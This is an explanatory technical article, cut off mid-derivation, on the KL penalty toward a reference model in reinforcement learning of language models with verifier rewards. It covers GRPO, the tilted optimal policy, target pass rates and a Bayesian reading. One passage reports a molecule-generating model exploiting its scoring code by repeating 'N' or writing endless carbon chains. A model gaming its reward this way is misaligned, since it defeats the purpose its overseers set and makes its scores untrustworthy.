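# KL regularisation toward a reference model when the reward is computed by a program

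## The KL penalty, the reference model and rewards computed by a program

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a language model on its own output. The model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring function assigns each response a number called the reward, and an optimiser changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Many training recipes also subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting version. This is called the KL penalty because the movement is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The penalty is best known from training on human preferences, where the reward comes from a second neural network fitted to people's judgments. In mathematics and programming, the reward now often comes from a short program that runs unit tests, checks a proof or compares a final answer with the known one. Some recipes that use such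 programs keep the penalty, while others, such as DAPO, drop it.

The *policy*, $\pi_\theta$, is the language model being trained, with parameters $\theta$. It defines a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a fixed copy of the model from which training starts. A *programmatic reward* is a reward computed by fixed code. The simplest case uses a *verifier*, a program that returns 1 if a response passes its check and 0 otherwise. RL with a verifier is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The *reference pass rate*, $p$, is the probability that a response sampled from the reference model passes on a given prompt.

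*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) uses a toy case with five possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first three pass, so the total probability of passing, $p$, is 0.50.

### KL divergence in two directions

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same responses,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)} .$$

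The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is the average, over samples from $P$, of the sample's log probability under $P$ minus its log probability under $Q$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the value.

Suppose training moves the toy model to a policy with probabilities 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01 and 0.01. The *reverse* KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is 1.22 nats. Its only positive term comes from the third response, to which the policy assigns probability 0.88 and the reference model 0.18; the other four terms are slightly negative. The *forward* KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$, is 1.72 nats, mostly from the last two responses, which have half of the reference model's probability and almost none of the policy's.

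The gap is wider in the extreme case of a policy that always gives the first response. Its reverse KL is $\log 10$, or 2.30 nats, but its forward KL is infinite because it never produces four responses that the reference model does. Reverse KL is large where the policy puts probability on responses the reference model rarely writes, and it stays finite however many of the reference model's responses the policy never produces. The KL penalty in RL is usually reverse KL, as *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) points out for GRPO, the training algorithm described below.

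### The penalised objective and how training pursues it

The quantity to maximise is expected reward minus the penalty:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The coefficient $\beta$ is an exchange rate between reward and nats. At $\beta=0.1$ the toy policy that always gives the first response scores $1-0.23=0.77$, while the untrained reference model scores 0.50. The distribution with the highest possible $J$ has a closed form, the reference model reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Training has to approach it by gradient steps.

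A verifier returns a bare 0 or 1, so there is nothing to differentiate through. REINFORCE, the policy-gradient method that Williams published in 1992, avoids the problem. Because $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the gradient of expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

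In practice, this means sampling responses, scoring them, and raising the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. With a 0/1 reward, only the passing samples contribute. Implementations therefore usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, so that the update also lowers the probability of failing samples. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. The reward minus the baseline is called the *advantage*.

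Sampling from a large model is slow, so it is efficient to take several gradient steps on each batch. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, which makes this safer by limiting the incentive to move far from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that generated the batch. For every token (a word or piece of a word), PPO computes the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and *clips* this ratio to between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token with positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%. PPO also trains a value network to predict future reward and uses its predictions as the baseline.

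Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), removes the value network. It samples a group of $G$ responses to one prompt and gives each the advantage

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)} .$$

If two of eight responses pass, each passing response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If only one passes, its advantage rises to 2.65. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out the algorithm for verifier rewards and includes a small constant to stabilise the standard deviation. The constant matters when all eight responses pass or all eight fail, because the standard deviation is then zero. Every advantage is also zero, so the KL penalty is the only part of the objective that still changes the policy.

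GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but puts the KL penalty directly into the loss, whereas the PPO recipe for language models includes it in the reward at each token. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model trained with GRPO, suggests that where the penalty goes matters because a penalty that accumulates over tokens may implicitly discourage long responses, which the training was meant to allow. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, counts three sets of weights for PPO (policy, reference model and value network) and two for GRPO (policy and reference model). GRPO keeps the reference model in memory only to compute the KL term.

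### Three things that are not the reference penalty

One is the entropy bonus. Some recipes add the policy's entropy, $H(\pi_\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\log\pi_\theta(y)]$, to the objective to keep samples varied. Expanding the KL divergence shows how much the two have in common:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta H(\pi_\theta)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)].$$

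The KL penalty contains an entropy bonus and a bonus for responses that the reference model makes probable. If the reference distribution is uniform, the second bonus is constant and only the entropy bonus remains. *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022) notes this equivalence. Language models are far from uniform, however. An entropy bonus alone rewards variety among random strings of tokens as much as variety among any other texts, whereas the reference penalty favours variety among texts that the reference model might plausibly write.

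Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain the policy, but clipping compares it with $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which training replaces with every new batch. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) describes clipping as a heuristic limit on the change between successive policies. Many small permitted changes can still add up to a policy far from the starting one.

A KL term can also measure distance from $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The PPO paper tested one as an alternative to clipping, halving its coefficient when an update fell well short of a target divergence and doubling it when an update overshot, and found that it performed worse than clipping. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that a KL term between successive policies, with a coefficient that varies by sample, reproduces the gradient of the clipped objective exactly. Papers often write $\beta$ for this coefficient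 as well as for the coefficient of the reference penalty. The KL term against $\pi_{\text{old}}$ shrinks to zero once the policy stops changing, so it affects the speed and stability of training but doesn't move the optimum, as the reference penalty does. GRPO in its original form uses both clipping against $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and a penalty against $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

### From control theory to language models

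The penalty began as a mathematical convenience. Kappen (2008, cited in later work as 2005), in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, studied how to steer a noisy system when the cost of steering is quadratic. He found that if noise and steering cost match in a certain way, a logarithmic transformation makes the non-linear equation for the optimal cost linear. Todorov introduced the KL divergence into the formulation in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*. His controller rescales the transition probabilities of an uncontrolled system and incurs a cost equal to the KL divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled probabilities, which also makes the central equation linear. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, then wrote the total cost of a trajectory as $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ plus expected state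 costs, with $q$ the uncontrolled behaviour, and recovered Kappen's quadratic cost as a limiting case. They named the class KL control problems. With negative cost as the reward and $q$ as the reference model, this is the penalised objective with $\beta=1$.

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, carried KL control over to neural sequence models, and their reward was a program. They trained a small recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs, froze a copy as the reference, and wrote rules from a composition textbook as code: stay in key, start on the tonic, resolve leaps, do not repeat a note excessively. Two of the algorithms they adapted had originally penalised divergence from the previous policy and from a uniform distribution. Jaques and colleagues substituted the pretrained network, because they wanted to keep what it had learned from real songs. (They used variants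 of Q-learning, which learns the value of each action, where current language-model recipes use policy gradients.)

Training with the rules cut the share of notes in excessively repeated passages from 63.3% to almost zero, and in the best variant it raised resolved leaps from 77.2% to 91.1%. Without the penalty, a model trained on the rules alone ended up producing notes with an average log-probability of −3.65 under the frozen network. That is equivalent to a probability of about 0.026, the same as picking at random among the 38 available actions. All three penalised variants stayed above that level. Listeners also preferred the penalised melodies to those of the original network, but the listening test seems to have left out the rules-only model, so we can't tell from it how much the penalty itself improved the sound.

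Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, took the penalty from Jaques and colleagues but learned the reward from human choices. They asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text and trained a reward model to predict the choices. They then used PPO to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on the reward $r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$, whose expectation is $J$. Runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so in some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence at a chosen value, 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description.

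The penalty served two purposes in this setting. The first was to keep samples where the reward model was reliable. A reward model fitted to text from the reference model has few training examples that resemble the output of a policy far from the reference, so its scores for that output may be meaningless. Ziegler and colleagues also tried collecting new human labels as the policy changed, which helped with summarisation but made little difference to the style tasks.

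The KL penalty's second purpose was to preserve fluency and variety. The raters judged style, and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that this need would remain even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. If one response has the highest reward, the unpenalised optimum still puts all probability on it. They concede that one might want only the single best output in tasks like translation, but reply that a full distribution carries information about the model's uncertainty, and that the single most likely output is often poor.

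### What a program changes

A reward model is an approximation fitted to a sample of text, whereas a proof checker applies the same rules to every proof, even one that the reference model would write once in a million attempts. The penalty's first job, in its original form, is therefore no longer needed. The program's criterion can still be wrong. In a second experiment, on molecules written as strings of characters, Jaques and colleagues noticed that their model could exploit the scoring code by writing "N" repeatedly or an endless chain of carbon atoms, and they added further rules to stop it. But such flaws affect a fixed set of outputs and do not necessarily grow with distance from the reference model.

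The reward is also usually coarse. A verifier returns 0 or 1, so the expected reward on a prompt is the policy's pass rate, and one nat of divergence lowers the objective by a fraction $\beta$ of the difference in reward between failure and success. By contrast, the music rules ranged from −100 for an excessively repeated note to 3 for a melody with a unique highest or lowest note, and Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their learned reward to mean 0 and variance 1.

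Researchers report that pass rate, averaged over prompts, as *pass@1*. The more general measure, *pass@k*, is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses passes. For a prompt with pass rate $q$ and independent samples, it equals $1-(1-q)^k$. A policy that passes half the time on every prompt scores 0.5 at pass@1 and 0.999 at pass@10, while one that always passes on 60% of prompts and never on the rest scores 0.6 at both. Pass@1 measures precision, and pass@k at large $k$ measures coverage, the range of problems a policy can solve. Dymetman notes that RLVR often raises pass@1 while coverage declines, sometimes to below that of the reference model.

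A 0/1 reward produces ties. A theorem may have thousands of valid proofs, all of which earn 1. Dymetman calls this a degeneracy, because infinitely many distributions reach the maximum expected reward. In the toy case, a policy that always gives the first response earns 1, and so does a policy that gives the three passing responses with probabilities 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, the proportions they have in the reference model. Plain REINFORCE does not favour either policy, so the reward alone neither forces nor prevents a collapse onto one answer. The KL penalty breaks the tie by subtracting $2.30\beta$ from the first policy's score and only $0.69\beta$ from the second's.

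## The best policy under the penalty when the reward is pass or fail

Every policy that always passes has an expected reward of 1, so expected reward alone does not distinguish between them. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) points out that one of these policies is the reference model with its failing responses removed. Dymetman contrasts this case with a reward that is highest for a single response, where only the policy that always gives that response maximises expected reward.

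When the KL penalty is subtracted from the reward, each prompt has exactly one best distribution over responses. The derivation below treats one prompt at a time and allows any distribution $q$, including ones that no network could represent.

### The optimum and its proof

Under the penalised objective, each response $y$ earns $r(y)$ and costs $\beta\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$. At the optimum, reward minus cost has to be the same for every response. If it were higher for one response than for another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would raise $J$. Setting the difference to a constant and solving for $q$ gives the *tilted distribution*:

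$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This argument finds the candidate, and a short calculation proves that nothing beats it. Take the reverse KL from any $q$ to $\pi_\beta$, substitute the definition of $\pi_\beta$, and collect terms:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\beta)&=\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(y)-\log\pi_\beta(y)\big]\\
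&=\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\log q(y)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)-\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(y)+\log Z\Big]\\
&=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_q[r(y)]+\log Z\\
&=\log Z-\tfrac{1}{\beta}J(q).
\end{aligned}$$

The second line uses $\log\pi_\beta=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}+r/\beta-\log Z$. The last line uses the definition of $J$. Rearranging gives

$$J(q)=\beta\big[\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\beta)\big].$$

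Only the KL term on the right depends on $q$. By Gibbs' inequality, that term is never negative and is zero only when $q=\pi_\beta$. So $\pi_\beta$ is the unique optimum, and its score is $\beta\log Z$. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) ends its own version of the proof with the same inequality.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) states the same fact in terms of the shortfall from the optimal score, which is exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|\pi_\beta)$ for any policy $q$. In the toy case with five responses and $\beta=1$, the tilted distribution gives the three passing responses probabilities 0.146, 0.322 and 0.263, and each failing response 0.134. It scores 0.62. The untrained reference model scores 0.50, and the difference of 0.12 equals its KL divergence to the tilted distribution.

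The identity also holds for policies that fall short of the optimum, so among the policies a network can represent, the one with the highest $J$ has the smallest reverse KL to $\pi_\beta$. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gradient of the penalised objective is $-\beta$ times the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_\beta)$. Policy-gradient training with the penalty therefore also trains the policy to match $\pi_\beta$, although that distribution is never written out explicitly.

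The best achievable score is $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]$. The expectation is over the reference model, so the score can be estimated before training starts. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) proposes sampling responses from the reference model and averaging $e^{r/\beta}$ over them. The estimate is noisy when $\beta$ is small, because a single pass then has a very large effect on the average. With eight samples and $\beta=0.1$, the estimate is 0 if none passes and 0.79 if one does.

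Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Normalization*, use the identity to estimate the pass rate. Substituting the reference model for $q$ gives $p=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\beta)$, so $\beta\log Z$ approximates the pass rate $p$ when the last term is small. They measure divergence from the policy that generated the latest batch, and in their runs the last term averaged under 0.004. The approximation depends on using that recent policy as the reference. With a fixed reference model, $\beta=0.1$ and a true pass rate of $p=0.1$, the estimate would be 0.77.

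### Pass rate and KL cost in closed form

For a 0/1 reward, $e^{r/\beta}$ takes two values, $e^{1/\beta}$ for a pass and 1 for a fail. The normalising constant is then

$$Z=1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}.$$

The *target pass rate* $\mu$ is the probability of passing under the tilted distribution, $\mu=p\,e^{1/\beta}/Z$. Dividing by the probability of failing, $(1-p)/Z$, removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

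For every prompt, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the reference model's odds of passing by $e^{1/\beta}$. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) derives the same equation in logarithmic form as a special case of a result on pass@k.

If the reference model solves a prompt one time in ten, its odds of passing are 1 to 9. At $\beta=1$ the multiplier is 2.72 and the target pass rate is 0.23. At $\beta=0.1$ the multiplier is about 22,000 and the target pass rate is above 0.999. If the reference model solves a prompt once in a million attempts, the target pass rate at $\beta=0.1$ is about 0.02.

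| Reference pass rate $p$ | Target $\mu$ at $\beta=1$ | Target $\mu$ at $\beta=0.1$ | Ceiling on KL cost, $-\log p$ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.961 | above 0.9999 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.731 | above 0.9999 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.232 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.957 | 6.91 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.022 | 13.82 |

If the reference model never passes on a prompt, the odds of passing stay at zero, and the best policy on that prompt is the reference model unchanged. More generally, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the penalty rules out any response to which the reference model gives probability zero. Language models give every string some probability, however, so the practical limit is how small that probability is.

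The tilted distribution does not reorder responses that got the same verdict. It multiplies every passing response's probability by $\mu/p$ and every failing response's by $(1-\mu)/(1-p)$. Since the KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of these factors, the KL cost of the optimum is

$$\kappa(\mu)=\mu\log\frac{\mu}{p}+(1-\mu)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-p}.$$

This is the KL divergence between two coin flips, one that comes up heads with probability $\mu$ and one with probability $p$. It doesn't depend on the number of possible responses or their length. Every other policy with the same pass rate has a larger KL divergence from the reference model. If one had a smaller divergence, it would have a higher $J$ than $\pi_\beta$, which is impossible.

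The slope of $\kappa$ at the optimum is $1/\beta$. So at $\beta=0.1$, raising the pass rate one percentage point above the optimum would increase the KL divergence by 0.1 nats.

As $\mu$ approaches 1, the second term of $\kappa$ vanishes and the first approaches $-\log p$. The policy therefore never needs a KL divergence above $-\log p$ nats to improve its accuracy on a prompt, even to 100%. For $p=0.5$ this limit is about 0.69 nats, which corresponds to doubling the probability of every passing response. For $p$ of one in a million it is 13.8 nats, and at $\beta=0.1$ the penalty would be 1.38, more than the reward for passing. A policy that always passed would then score below the untrained model, which is why the target in the table is so low.

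### The limit of a small penalty

Lowering $\beta$ raises the target pass rate toward 1. In the limit the failing responses have probability zero and the passing ones keep their relative probabilities. The limit is the *filtered model*,

$$\pi^*(y)=\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/p & \text{if } y \text{ passes,}\\ 0 & \text{if } y \text{ fails.}\end{cases}$$

In the toy case this is the policy with probabilities 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 on the three passing responses.

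The filtered model is also the passing distribution closest to the reference model. For any $q$ that always passes, every response it produces satisfies $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)=p\,\pi^*(y)$, and so

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\log\frac{q(y)}{p\,\pi^*(y)}\Big]=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log p .$$

The second term is the same for every such $q$, and the first is zero only for $q=\pi^*$. A policy that always passes therefore has a KL divergence of at least $-\log p$ from the reference model, and more if it changes the relative probabilities of the passing responses. The toy policy that always gives the first response has a KL divergence of 2.30 nats, of which 0.69 is the minimum for always passing and 1.61 comes from favouring one passing response over the others.

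The penalty only weakly breaks the tie that expected reward leaves. Two policies that always pass differ in $J$ only by $\beta$ times the difference in their KL divergences from the reference model. At $\beta=0.001$ the filtered model beats the single-answer policy by 0.0016. For comparison, one extra pass in a thousand samples raises expected reward by 0.001. Dymetman stresses that the order of operations matters. The filtered model ranks above the single-answer policy for every positive $\beta$, but setting $\beta$ to exactly zero removes the ranking and returns training to plain REINFORCE.

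The advantage also holds only between policies with equal pass rates. Dymetman compares two policies on the toy case, one that stays close to the filtered model but fails 7% of the time, and one that gives the third response a probability of 0.88 and fails 2% of the time. The second policy's pass rate is 0.05 higher and its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.78 nats higher, so it scores higher when $\beta$ is below about 0.064. Such comparisons matter only if the network cannot represent the filtered model. In that case they determine which policies training moves toward, and Dymetman argues that these will be policies that repeat a few answers.

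### Why the limit cannot be the training target

As the penalty shrinks, the best policy approaches the filtered model $\pi^*$, but minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$ directly is not a workable way to reach it, because this divergence is infinite for every ordinary language model. Reverse KL averages $\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$ over the policy's own samples, and the denominator is zero for a failing response. A language model picks each token with a softmax, which gives every token positive probability, so some failing response always has positive probability too. The divergence is infinite whether a policy fails once in a billion attempts or half the time, so minimising it can't favour the policy that fails less often.

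The tilted distributions themselves are no exception. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\|\pi^*)$ is infinite at every positive $\beta$, even though $\pi_\beta$ converges to $\pi^*$ by other measures. One is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which here equals $1-\mu$. Another is the forward divergence, for which Dymetman's formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\beta)=\log\Big(1+\frac{1-p}{p}e^{-1/\beta}\Big)=-\log\mu .$$

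At a target pass rate of 0.9, the total variation distance between the best policy and the reference model conditioned on passing is 0.1, and the forward KL divergence is 0.105. Kruszewski and colleagues had already proved convergence in total variation, but Dymetman believes that the forward KL result is new.

The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$, stays finite because it averages over samples from the filtered model, all of which pass, and a language model gives each of them nonzero probability. Minimising it is therefore a workable way to train toward the filtered model. With reverse KL, training must target a tilted distribution, which requires choosing a $\beta$.

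### Choosing a pass rate instead of β

Dymetman considers $\beta$ a poor thing to specify, because its value says little about the policy that results. Suppose that the aim is a pass rate of 0.9. Solving the odds equation for $\beta$ gives

$$\beta=\frac{1}{\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}+\log\frac{1-p}{p}} .$$

To reach a 90% pass rate, a reference model that passes 10% of the time needs a $\beta$ of about 0.23, and one that passes 50% of the time needs about 0.45. One that already passes 90% of the time needs an infinite $\beta$, which means no training at all. Using one $\beta$ with several starting models therefore mixes up how strong each model was with how far training was supposed to take it. One proposal is to fix the target pass rate $\mu$, estimate the reference model's pass rate $p$ from a batch of its samples, and compute $\beta$ from the two.

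The same $\beta$ can give very different results on different tasks. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with a penalty toward the initial policy and coefficients from 0.001 to 0.3. At 0.3, pass@8 was 0.825 on PantryPlan and 0.207 on MathIR. Difficulty alone does not explain the low MathIR score, since a competing method that replays stored solutions reached 0.816 on MathIR and 0.797 on PantryPlan. The experiment did not isolate the reference pass rate as the cause, but the odds formula gives reason to expect a difference of this kind.

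The argument for choosing a target pass rate $\mu$ instead of $\beta$ is strongest for a single prompt. A training set has thousands of prompts, with reference pass rates $p$ from zero to one, so a single $\beta$ gives each a different target. Fixing $\mu$ instead requires a separate $\beta$ for each prompt, which causes problems when $p is very high or very low. A prompt with $p=0.95$ would need a negative $\beta$ to reach $\mu=0.9$, which amounts to rewarding failure. A prompt with $p=10^{-6}$ needs $\beta=0.062$ to reach the same target, but a hundred reference samples will almost certainly contain no pass, so they give no usable estimate of $p$ for computing $\beta$.

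Matrenok and colleagues do set a separate coefficient for each prompt, though for a different purpose. They replace expected reward with pass@k, keep the penalty, and show that the optimum is still a tilted distribution, now with the coefficient

$$\beta_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\beta}{k(1-\mu)^{k-1}} ,$$

where $\mu$ is the pass rate of the optimum itself. They estimate $p$ once from a stored set of reference samples and solve for $\mu$ numerically. The coefficient grows steeply on prompts that the policy would otherwise solve almost every time. With $\beta=0.1$ and $k=8$, a prompt with $p=0.5$ gets an effective coefficient of about 4 and a target of 0.56, because eight attempts at that rate almost always include a pass. A prompt with $p=0.001$ gets 0.16 and a target of 0.31. Under the ordinary objective with the same $\beta$, both targets would be above 0.95.

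### The scale of the reward

Some implementations return −1 for a failure and +1 for a pass. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimum, because the constant cancels between the numerator and $Z$. The optimum depends only on the gap between the two rewards, divided by $\beta$. With −1 and +1 the gap is 2, so the odds multiplier is $e^{2/\beta}$, the same as for a 0/1 reward with half the coefficient. At $p=0.1$ and $\beta=1$, the target pass rate is 0.45, compared with 0.23 for a 0/1 reward. Penalties in two papers that report the same $\beta$ may therefore differ quite a lot in strength if the reward values differ.

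GRPO changes the scale in a less obvious way, since it divides the reward by its standard deviation within the group. For a pass rate $p_{\text{old}}$ under the policy that generated the samples, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p_{\text{old}}(1-p_{\text{old}})}$. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the consequence for GRPO without clipping. Apart from a small stabilising constant, the odds multiplier becomes

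$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{\text{old}}(1-p_{\text{old}})}}\Big).$$

The standard deviation of a 0/1 reward is at most 0.5, so the exponent is at least $2/\beta$. GRPO's effective penalty is therefore at most half its nominal penalty.

The multiplier now depends on the current policy, so the target changes as the policy changes. With $\beta=1$ and a starting pass rate of $p=0.1$, solving each round exactly takes the pass rate to 0.76, then 0.53, then 0.45, where it settles. Mroueh proves that any fixed point lies above the reference pass rate if that rate is neither 0 nor 1. There can be more than one fixed point, and for some settings the pass rate never settles.

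Resetting the reference model also changes the effective scale. If training reaches the optimum and the next round uses that optimum as its reference, the exponents add up. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that $k$ rounds with coefficient $\beta$ have the same optimum as one round with $\beta/k$. Ten rounds at $\beta=1$ therefore produce the same policy as one round at $\beta=0.1$, if every round reaches its optimum.

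### How close training gets

These formulas describe the distribution that training aims for. Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse an idealised case in which training does reach it. They assume exact gradients and a separate parameter for every response, and they use natural policy gradient, an update rule that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the distribution. Each step then multiplies the remaining error in the parameters by $1-\eta\beta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

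If such a run starts at the reference model, every policy it produces is a tilted distribution whose exponent grows from 0 toward $1/\beta$. With $\eta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the exponent is 6.5 after ten steps and its limit is 10, so stopping there has the same effect as choosing $\beta=0.15$. A short run can therefore end closer to the reference model than the best policy for its $\beta$.

Real networks share parameters across responses and are trained on only sampled gradients. Mroueh trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO and $\beta=0.1$ on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the average pass rate on the test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. With that coefficient the exponent is at least 20, which would raise the pass rate to almost 1 even for a prompt with $p=0.001$. Part of the gap comes from questions that the reference model never solved, where the pass rate hardly moved,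 as the formula implies. Mroueh attributes the rest of the gap to computational and statistical errors. The trained policy was evidently far from the optimum, and at settings like these the length of training probably affects the final pass rate more than $\beta$ does.

### Partial credit

A program can also return a graded reward, such as the share of unit tests that a piece of code passes. The proof of the identity does not depend on the reward being 0 or 1, so the optimum is still the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. But near misses are now upweighted too. With ten tests, a response that passes all of them is upweighted only $e^{0.1/\beta}$ times as much as one that passes nine. At $\beta=0.1$ that factor is 2.7, whereas under pass-or-fail scoring it would be 22,000.

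Replacing a graded reward with a pass-or-fail one can greatly change the best policy. Suppose that 1% of the reference model's programs pass all ten tests, 50% pass nine, and the rest pass none. If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, the best policy at $\beta=0.1$ writes a fully correct program about 5% of the time and one that passes nine tests about 95% of the time. If the reward is 1 when all ten tests pass and 0 otherwise, the best policy at the same $\beta$ writes a fully correct program more than 99% of the time. Even at $\beta=0.02$, the best policy under the graded reward does so only about 75% of the time.

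As $\beta$ goes to zero, the optimal policy under a graded reward approaches the reference model conditioned on achieving the highest reward of any response. If many programs pass every test, this limit is the same filtered model as before. If only one response gets the top score, the limit puts all its probability on that response, so the penalty preserves no diversity.

The expected reward still rises steadily as $\beta$ falls, but Dymetman notes that the simple formulas linking it to $\beta$ and to the KL divergence no longer apply, because these relationships now depend on the whole distribution of scores under the reference model. A target of 0.9 is also less informative, since the policy could be fully correct nine times in ten or always fail one of ten tests. One way to avoid both problems is to run all the tests and return a single 0 or 1, which Mroueh lists among the standard forms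 of verifiable reward. However, a program that passes nine of the ten tests then gets the same reward as one that doesn't compile.

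## The penalty as Bayesian updating

The tilted distribution has the same form as Bayes' theorem. The theorem starts with a probability distribution over hypotheses, the *prior*. It multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed evidence if that hypothesis were true, and rescales the products to sum to 1, which gives the *posterior*. In $\pi_\beta(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, the reference model corresponds to the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ corresponds to the likelihood, and $Z$ rescales the products.

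Korbak and colleagues argue that RL with a KL penalty is actually a form of Bayesian inference. A language model is a probability distribution over texts, so it can serve as a prior. The reward can serve as evidence if we read it as the logarithm of a likelihood, up to the scale $\beta$. Bayes' theorem then makes the tilted distribution the posterior. A network usually can't represent that posterior exactly, so RL with the penalty optimises toward the closest distribution that the network can represent, as measured by reverse KL. Statisticians call this *variational inference*. The mathematics follows once we accept the model as a prior and the reward as evidence, but one could reject either interpretation.

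### The evidence lower bound

A likelihood is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, but $e^{r/\beta}$ does for every passing response. Korbak and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that rewards are never positive, and they set $\beta$ to 1. For a 0/1 reward and any $\beta$, it is enough to subtract 1 from every reward, which leaves the optimum unchanged. We can then define a binary variable $O$ by

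$$P(O=1\,|\,y)=e^{(r(y)-1)/\beta}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y \text{ passes,}\\ e^{-1/\beta} & \text{if } y \text{ fails.}\end{cases}$$

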